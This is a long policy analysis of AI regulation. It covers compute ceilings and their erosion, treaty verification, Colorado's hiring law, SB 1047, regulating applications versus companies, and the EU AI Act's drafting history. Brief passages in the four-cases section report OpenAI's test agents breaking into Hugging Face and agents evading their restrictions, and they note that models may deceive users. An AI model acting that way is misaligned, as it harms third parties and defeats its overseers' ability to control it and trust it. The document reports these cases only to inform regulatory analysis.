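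A third approach is to stop people from building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, six months before the bill to ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would immediately halt construction nationwide until Congress passed safeguards ensuring that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the gains, and that data centres don't raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

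The halt applies to new facilities. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines an AI data centre in two ways. The first definition covers any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale", without a numerical threshold. The second covers any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. It would apply to a new scientific supercomputer like Frontier, the liquid-cooled machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that draws more than 20 megawatts at full load, even if nobody ran AI on it.

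The bill has a large gap as a limit on training, because companies could keep using their existing data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In principle it could perform 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, in about eight days. A building halt would slow later growth, and it would help people who live near a proposed site more than a training limit would. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred the moratorium bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists a House version from June that is also in committee.

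### How a fixed ceiling loosens

Because the same capability takes fewer operations each year, a fixed ceiling permits more and more capable models. The newest estimate of the rate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in late October. Tadepalli combines four earlier estimates into an improvement of 0.92 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.5. After t years, a run at the ceiling achieves what would have taken

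10^24 × e^(0.92 × t)

operations at the start. After two years this is about 6.3 × 10^24, the size of the example run that the treaty would have forbidden on its first day. After five years it is about 10^26, California's threshold.

The rate is very uncertain. Half the weight in Tadepalli's average goes to the falling cost of running models rather than training them. The other three estimates concern training and average just under a factor of two a year, but they rely mostly on older models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for training compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues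 work, looks at how fast cheaper models caught up with earlier leaders between 2023 and 2025. It reports a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 if the author weights the results by judgment.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What a 10^24 run matches after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^26 | 10^29 |
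| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10^30 |

These projections assume that methods would improve as fast under a ceiling as they do now. Much past progress came from changes that help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. For a run of 10^16 operations, a decade of improvements may have raised efficiency by a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. Under a ceiling, developers would lose the gains that appear only at larger sizes.

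That would slow the erosion but probably wouldn't stop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with a fixed amount of computing power might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The treaty's ceiling is also far above 10^16. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year for runs of 10^23, which is close to Tadepalli's figure. The faster estimates are therefore the most doubtful over five years, but they may be right about the first year or two, when developers can still apply what they have recently learned. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow the erosion further.

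The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, which *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency do. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. If algorithms improved at Tadepalli's rate, keeping the permitted capability constant would mean cutting the threshold for the ban from 10^24 operations to about 10^22 within five years, and the threshold for monitoring from 10^22 to 10^20. A single H100 can perform 10^20 operations in little more than a day, so officials would have to watch individual chips, which the treaty's limit of 16 was meant to avoid.

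Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If this continued, the computing power of 16 H100s would cost about $68,000 after five years, and far more people could afford a cluster just below the limit.

### Capability that the count misses

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when somebody uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can improve a model's results after training by giving it more computing power for each answer, so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model answered at once, but only 10^24 if it could work on each answer for longer. The thresholds in the European law, and in an American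 executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, did not count this extra computing.

Regulators could count the computing power that people use to run a model, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of the model's potential. But a developer can't know during training how long customers will later run the model on a problem. The cost of running models is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

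How much this weakens a training ceiling depends on how much extra work it takes to make a model dangerous. Barnett points out that if it takes a lot, people could do it only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching. But a leading model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. If a model were dangerous when run on so few chips, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters, so Barnett thinks governments should act before anyone trains such a model.

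Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can improve a model a lot with little extra training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A regulator ranking the two by total training operations would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

The formula also undercounts reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the scores. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and a developer may discard most of the attempts, so the writing can take more computing power than the learning. SB 53 and the treaty both include reinforcement learning in their totals, and the treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for existing models would restrict it directly. Both texts would be clearer if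 they specified whether discarded attempts count.

A developer can also train a new model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), a method known as distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability and took 3% of the computing power to train. If that ratio held for a modern model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a copy would need 9 × 10^23, just below the treaty's ban. The ratio may not hold, since DistilBERT did much simpler tasks than a modern chatbot. A regulator could close this loophole by adding the teacher's operations to the student's total, but many ordinary models would then be over the limit, because developers often train on text generated by other models.

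Finally, a developer can spread the work over many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay off the register, would cost about $50 million in total. Together they could perform 10^24 operations in about a week if communication between them caused no delay. In practice they would take longer, because the sites have to exchange updates over ordinary connections. But reinforcement learning needs fewer such exchanges, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, so it suits this arrangement better than pre-training does.

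The treaty would make such a network illegal, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but the network would be hard to find. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the limit of 16. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might hide the traffic and that a lower limit would mean more intrusive searches.

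### Whether size is a guide to danger

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, has long objected that the size of a training run is a poor measure of a model's danger. He also expects that as computers improve, rules written for the largest companies will come to cover small ones. Epoch AI's figures support his second point, as the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Beyond Training* describes a stronger objection by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, that computing power and risk don't have a stable relationship and don't always rise together.

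The computing power used to train a model is a reasonable guide to its potential for harm among similar models of the same year, but a poor one across different kinds of model or over several years. A general-purpose model trained with more computing power can usually do more things, including harmful ones, than a smaller model its developer built by the same methods. But a specialised model of virus genomes might need little computing power and still help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous, while an enormous model that only translated novels might harm no one.

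Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only selects models for closer inspection. A hospital can use a crude test to decide which patients see a specialist, because the specialist will correct most of the test's mistakes. On this view, the developer of a harmless large model loses some time and money on an evaluation, and the regulator can use other tests to look for small dangerous models. The reply works well for European and Californian law. It also works for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under the treaty, because inspectors examine the code, the data and often the model itself.

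A compute threshold does not work as a first filter when it is an outright ban, because no closer inspection follows. Nobody can find out that a model above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is harmless, since nobody may train it. If the limit rules out a harmless model, everyone loses that model, whereas a threshold that triggered inspection would only have required the developer to have it evaluated.

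Supporters of a ban therefore need another argument, and Scher and colleagues offer one. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would instead limit the computing power used in training to a level at which models have so far seemed safe, with some room for better algorithms. This precaution is reasonable for somebody who thinks a single failure could be irreversible, but somebody who expects to correct most failures has little reason to give up so many harmless models. The power to grant exemptions narrows the disagreement, because a limit with generous exemptions works much like a strict licensing system, and inspectors could again examine the models that were allowed.

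A government would also need a capability-based rule to cover small, dangerous models, because neither a ban nor a licence requirement above a computing-power ceiling applies to them.

### What inspectors could check now

Ansari finds that the rules on thresholds in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, and that none of these governments has an independent technical way to check them.

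Some checks would be possible immediately. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections, for billing. Software can use these records, together with measurements of power and network traffic, to recognise AI training. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of network. But the customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software on people who disguise their work. Billing records also don't cover companies that own their chips.

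Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared one. Neither can distinguish a language model from a climate simulation without other evidence. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. A court would want to know that before punishing anyone.

Inspectors could also watch whether anybody takes chips in or out of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of fences and gates as feasible in less than two years, since most data centres already have the cameras and would mainly have to share them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and looking for signs of secret construction in news reports and social media.

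Determining what the chips are computing is the hardest part. The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. The H100 already has counters that track its operations. Engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software, so they would be adequate for a cooperative company but not for a hostile government. Until better meters exist, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

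Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a government could enforce a ceiling on companies within its own borders fairly soon, because it already has legal access to their buildings and accounts, and the companies have a lot to lose. Two rival governments would have much less to rely on when checking each other. They could confirm that declared chips were still in place, but they could not be confident that nobody was using them for forbidden training or that there were no smaller clusters elsewhere. If they distrusted the monitoring, Barnett's last resort would be to disconnect the chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they were off. That would be convincing, but the chips could no longer run the AI services that most of these proposals try to preserve.

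Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, that time falls to less than six months after two years. At the costs Gan assumes, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement fail from the start.

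These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how long a real agreement would last. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, for example, while Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine. Slower growth would lengthen the period, but any growth has an effect in the same direction. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last for decades if necessary. It limits training runs and tracks new chips, but doesn't cap how many chips the declared data centres may hold. To make the treaty last that long, its members would have to add such a cap or make monitoring much cheaper.

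## The argument for regulating applications

A limit on computing power applies whatever people do with a model. Many engineers and investors want the reverse, a law that applies to what people do, whatever model they use. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI harms people when somebody uses it for something harmful.
2. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee or control every use.
3. Existing law already governs many of the harmful uses.

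They conclude that any new rules should attach to applications, and that developers should be free to build and publish models.

### Motors, word processors and hammers

Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, as Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* recounts. The same motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Governments regulate those products separately, and a manufacturer held responsible for all of them would sell very few motors.

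In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng praises two American measures that follow this principle. One was a new federal ban on fake product reviews. Ng doubts that anyone could train a model to refuse to write such reviews, because a spammer and an honest customer would ask for help in the same words. The other was the DEFIANCE Act, then a bill before Congress, which would penalise people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. It would also apply to someone who drew the image by hand in Microsoft Paint.

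Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a similar point in April 2024, when California's legislature was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047. He said that a model's creator can't guarantee it will be used harmlessly, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can (comments reproduced in Willison, 2024). He argued that if the law held creators liable for harmful uses, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build models. He wanted rules for risky uses in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum has since published an article titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

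The venture capital firm a16z bases its argument more on existing law. It argues that a murderer is guilty whatever the weapon, and that legislators don't respond to a hammer attack by regulating how companies make hammers. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still limits what AI tools may do with patients' records.

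Several of these people would gain from the rule they recommend. Ng has stakes in AI start-ups, and a16z invests in them. But some academics who are much more sceptical of the industry reach a similar conclusion, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits. The argument's third premise is more modest than the hammer comparison suggests. Ng wanted Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act because existing law didn't deal adequately with deepfakes.

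### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have regulated models by size. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment limited it to those whose computing cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such harm.

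Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

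Only the first of these complaints supports regulating applications. The second is that size is a poor guide to danger. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A legislature could address this complaint by testing small models too.

Newsom rejected one way of regulating developers, but his message doesn't support leaving them unregulated. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish theirs.

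### A hiring program in Colorado

A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 regulates AI according to its use. Suppose a retailer in Denver receives 400 applications for a job and has a program rank them so its managers can interview the top 20. A software vendor built the program on GPT-6.2 Astra and sells it to recruiters.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers the program because the program processes personal data and its ranking affects who gets a job. The act applies to decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It would still apply if the vendor had used a small statistical model instead of Astra, but not if the retailer used Astra only to translate or summarise applications for a manager to read.

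The vendor must tell the retailer what the program is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how people should review its results. It must also report significant updates. OpenAI would have no such duties unless it had designed, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of a hiring tool. This exemption is roughly what Howard wanted for the makers of general tools.

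The retailer has to tell applicants that it uses the program, though a prominent notice on its recruitment page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting somebody, it must explain the decision and the program's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for more details, correct factual errors such as a wrong employment date, and request a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not defer to the ranking. But the retailer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and applicants can't demand a correction of the score itself.

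Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act provides $46,190 for this work in its first budget year, on the assumption that the department will need an extra two-fifths of a full-time position.

An applicant who suffers discrimination can still sue under older state laws. The court would divide the fault between the retailer and the vendor. If it awarded $100,000 and found the retailer 70% responsible, the retailer would normally pay $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. The vendor couldn't use its contract to make the retailer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. But if the vendor had sold the program only for scheduling shifts and the retailer had used it to rank applicants, the vendor would owe nothing under this part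 of the act.

For medical diagnosis, by contrast, the act's main duties don't apply to devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees. Outside hiring, hospitals are also exempt from most of these duties and need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. This fits the third premise, since an existing regulator already checks the devices.

The hiring rules depend heavily on rejected applicants noticing that something is wrong. If half of the 400 applicants were women and the program chose 13 men and 7 women, each rejected woman would receive an explanation of only her own case, so none of them would see the pattern. Colorado's previous law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to look for it.

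That law never took effect. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI, and it created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the new act drops, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new act also drops compulsory impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The legislature had already postponed the 2024 law to June 2026. In April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement. A pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might have delayed the new act too, according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but in late November the act was still due to start on schedule, on the same day as California's rules on automated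 decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. One difficulty is deciding how much a program must contribute to a decision before the act applies. An August draft offered a low threshold and a high one, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

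Businesses thus fought a law regulating uses about as hard as they had fought SB 1047, in both cases partly because of the cost of complying. Regulating applications may spare model developers, but it shifts the cost to the companies that use their models.

### Safety as a matter of context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give a deeper reason for looking beyond the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that nobody can tell whether a model's output is harmful without knowing how it will be used. A phishing email, for instance, might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, and an honest colleague might send the same message. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

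They think the same applies to biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are ordinary questions about biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

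Even when users are honest, how well a system works depends on where it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A regulator who had examined only the developer's results would have approved it. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can test a general-purpose model in advance with tools that don't exist yet, and recommends evaluating it continuously in real use.

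Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They also say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to accidents. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It argues that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful.

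The phishing example has also become less representative since 2024. Models then mostly wrote text for people to use elsewhere. An agent that carries out a whole phishing attack writes the email, builds the malicious page it links to and collects the stolen passwords, so it has much more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model would lack. An attacker can still hide the purpose by giving each step to a separate copy, and an agent testing a bank's security at the bank's request does much the same things as a thief's agent. The argument is still sound for many tasks, but developers can now do more about misuse than it implied.

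If the model can't be the main safeguard, something outside the model has to be. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work equally well against emails that people write. They also want companies that host models to monitor them for misuse and report it. A host can recognise a criminal more easily from hundreds of requests over a month than from one. They concede that defences of this kind impose large costs on everyone else while developers keep the profits, and that the law has no good way to make developers contribute.

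Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, broaden this into a general strategy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become better able to withstand attacks and failures. They call this resilience the most neglected defence. The need for it is already visible in American critical infrastructure, where Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that companies are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

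Kapoor and colleagues oppose some restrictions on applications. They criticise people who would defend existing institutions by limiting the adoption of AI, such as by banning AI legal advice or resisting self-driving cars. In medicine, they would ask how to make drug trials faster without making them less reliable. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, which matters because resilience takes years to build. An email scanner needs only an update, but replacing a water company's old control systems is a large construction project.

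### Four cases

The argument for regulating applications is most convincing when a person chooses a harmful use and the law can reach that person. In each of these four cases, at least one of those conditions is uncertain or unmet.

A man downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write thousands of emails in which he poses as the victims' relatives. All three premises hold in this case. The harm comes from what he does, the model's maker can't stop him, and fraud is already a crime. A rule on models would do little good, because he could remove the safeguards and because an email asking a relative for money is often innocent.

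Yet punishing the fraudster requires finding him. If AI lets him write to a hundred times as many people and he works from a country that won't extradite him, even an adequate fraud law won't help his victims. Banks can delay suspicious payments and refund some of the losses, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. If he were trying to start an epidemic instead, nobody could undo the harm, so a government would have a much better reason to restrict the release of a model that gave him substantial help.

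If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights from a laboratory before the model is released, the first premise may still be true, since the weights harm nobody until somebody runs them. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the service will ignore any rule on how it may use the model, so the law can make a difference only before the theft.

Governments already regulate the storage of explosives as well as their use. Stored dynamite hurts nobody, but the law requires its owner to lock it up because a thief won't comply with rules on blasting. Defenders of use-based rules can answer that an AI company already has a strong reason to protect its model, but that reason only justifies spending up to what the model is worth to the company. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the company has too little reason to pay for the best protection.

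**A system that acts against its developer during testing.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had chosen to use them that way. Existing law fits such a case badly because hacking offences generally require a person who intended the intrusion. Hugging Face might sue OpenAI for negligence, but a lawsuit could only compensate it after the harm was done. Anton Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that autonomy upsets the usual division of blame, in which customers are responsible for misusing a product and makers for its defects. The more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is to attribute its acts to any person or company.

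The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same model behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the setting that mattered was OpenAI's own test environment, which no rule on customers' applications would cover. A legislature could classify testing as a use and regulate it, but it would then be regulating development.

Customers are also badly placed to deal with a model that deceives people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users would have little ability to detect such a tendency and might themselves be deceived.

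Suppose a company never sells its best model and uses it only for its own research, to design the next model. Colorado's act would impose no duties, since the model makes no decision about anyone's job, home or loan. The act also expressly exempts developers of tools used solely for research that involves no such decisions. If the company had the model trade shares instead, financial regulators could intervene, because they regulate trading regardless of who does it.

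A legislature could close this gap by adding automated AI research to its list of high-risk applications. ControlAI's draft bill for Britain would go further and forbid it. The dispute between regulating technology and regulating applications is therefore partly about which applications count. But a rule on research is harder to enforce than a rule on hiring, because a rejected applicant can complain to the attorney general, while a secret research project has no customers who might notice it.

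### Too many uses to police one by one

In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris, an AI security adviser, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating a general-purpose model through its uses was a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He said that nobody could count the uses of ChatGPT, and that people might apply it to health care one day, space exploration the next and software engineering the day after.

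Defenders of regulating applications can answer that the law doesn't need to list every application. Colorado's AI act covers hiring decisions without listing the programs used to make them, just as fraud law doesn't list methods of deceiving people. Regulators also divide the work according to their expertise, so a medical regulator doesn't have to consider AI used in spacecraft.

This answer works for harms that legislators already recognise. It is less convincing for new ones, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, because AI may open up scientific, commercial and military activities that don't exist yet. Leicht adds that some harms come from many products together. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, no regulator could have prevented it by assessing each phone or application when it went on sale. He also complains that separate regulators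 each see one danger and overlook the benefits elsewhere. This argument is weaker, because rules on uses can separate benefits from dangers better than rules on models can. The same knowledge might help a model tutor a child and advise a criminal, so restricting the model would block both uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to the burden of complying with rules on applications. They examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required AI developers and distributors, and all but small businesses that used AI, to write impact assessments for any system that materially affected access to jobs or services. The bill counted the minor choices that led to a decision as decisions themselves. An employer might therefore have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw a job advertisement on social media, or a chatbot used to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that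 such rules would discourage people from experimenting to find out what a new technology is good for.

Colorado's legislators avoided much of this burden by excluding advertising, search, routine scheduling and tools that only draft or summarise from their act. But the exclusions also reduce the protection. If an advertising algorithm never shows a vacancy to older people, for example, they won't apply, so rules for programs that rank applicants won't protect them.

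Harris thought that a government should regulate both models and applications, and that the most extreme risks came from the model itself. For most everyday harms, the defenders of use-based rules have the better case, since a harmful act is easier to identify than a harmful model and the law can often reach the person responsible. But their argument doesn't justify leaving development unregulated, because it assumes that someone chooses how the model is used.

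### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced systems, rather than the models or their uses. They think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because developers keep changing their systems and one weak point can affect many of them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what the manufacturer does later doesn't usually make it more dangerous, but they supervise banks because a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight.

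Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research aimed at AI models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person, or better. The description of these models is about as vague as the American bill's comparison with people, but the vagueness matters less here because the spending threshold excludes nearly everyone and a company that misjudged the wording might face only a reporting duty, not a prison sentence.

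Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the particular duties open. Under a mild law, a company would report regularly on dangerous abilities or tendencies in any system it is training, storing or using, and would also report major decisions between those reports. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which is a recurring problem if duties begin with each release. A stricter law could require outside auditors or a chief risk officer who answers to the board. The strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with licences, constant inspections and security checks on staff.

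This approach deals much better with the last three of the four cases. A regulator could require a company to protect its weights and vet its employees, whether or not it had released anything. It could demand a report on agents that evaded their restrictions during a test, and ask how the company uses its models internally. An outside supervisor might have recognised the warning signs that OpenAI's managers missed before the Hugging Face attack, though one who received only periodic reports might have learned of them too late.

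Some laws already move in this direction. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. 葉 reports that a new Illinois law requires annual independent audits.

A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long treated businesses under common control as one, and that this would be obvious because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

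They have no comparable answer for dangerous models that cost much less to develop. Their law would not cover the fraudster, or a small company that trained a specialised model of virus genomes for a few million dollars. They think governments might consider strict controls on possessing and using such models if they became widespread. But they worry about personal liberty and doubt that the controls would work without close international cooperation. They favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure instead, much as Kapoor and colleagues do.

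Regulating companies also leaves open whether to allow the most dangerous research at all. A supervisor with the powers of a nuclear regulator could effectively ban a training run by refusing permission, while one who could only read reports would have to let it go ahead.

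## How the EU AI Act came to regulate models as well as uses

The European Union has made the most thorough attempt so far to regulate AI by its applications. Its AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses, but the version legislators adopted in 2024 also has a chapter on general-purpose models. By late 2026 officials were enforcing that chapter, while the rules on high-risk uses had not yet taken effect.

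### The 2021 draft

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, based its draft of the AI Act on product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates how such law works with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use in roads and dams. A manufacturer must meet different standards depending on whether it sells the fabric for roads or for dams. The Commission likewise wanted the requirements for an AI system to depend on its "intended purpose", the use the seller describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents.

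The draft banned four practices: harmful manipulation by techniques people don't notice, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

Most of the duties applied to high-risk uses. The draft listed these in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration, and added safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. A company selling a system for one of these uses would have to manage its risks from design onwards, train it on data suited to the people it would assess, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The duties for other uses were light. Companies would have to make sure their chatbots disclosed that they were machines, and people who made deepfakes would have to label them.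 The draft set no new duties for spam filters.

### One model with three customers

Suppose a developer sells the same language model to a hospital, a recruiter and a game studio. The hospital uses it to suggest diagnoses, the recruiter to rank job applicants, and the studio to write dialogue. Under the draft, the hospital's and the recruiter's uses would be high-risk and the studio's would not, although the developer didn't train the model for any of them in particular.

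The developer couldn't have met the high-risk requirements in advance. Its training data had to suit the people the system would assess, but the hospital's patients differ from the recruiter's applicants, and the developer finished training before it had either customer. It also couldn't test for every possible use. Boine and Rolnick mention, for example, researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

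The customers would have had trouble complying too. The recruiter would have had to document training data it had never seen, and probably to train the model further. Boine and Rolnick expected some customers to ignore the law and others to avoid general-purpose models in high-risk settings. The rest could try to comply, but many would be schools, courts and local authorities without the money or expertise.

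The Commission could have foreseen the problem, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the draft appeared. Boine and Rolnick think officials stuck too closely to a policy paper from February 2020, when public debate was mostly about bias in statistical tools like COMPAS.

### The Council changes its mind

The draft then went to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the European Parliament. In November 2021 the Council proposed that a general-purpose system should legally be treated as having no intended purpose, so selling one would trigger no duties. Anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose would take on the provider's duties. In the example, the developer would have no duties, and the recruiter would be responsible for a model it couldn't inspect.

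In May 2022 the Council reversed its position: developers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be used in high-risk ways, unless their instructions explicitly excluded such uses. Boine and Rolnick expected developers to exclude those uses. The developer in the example could then no longer openly sell to the hospital or the recruiter, but it would have no duties if they used the model anyway.

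The Council's final text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only once the Commission worked out how to adapt them. Negotiators settled this text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council adopted it on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online.

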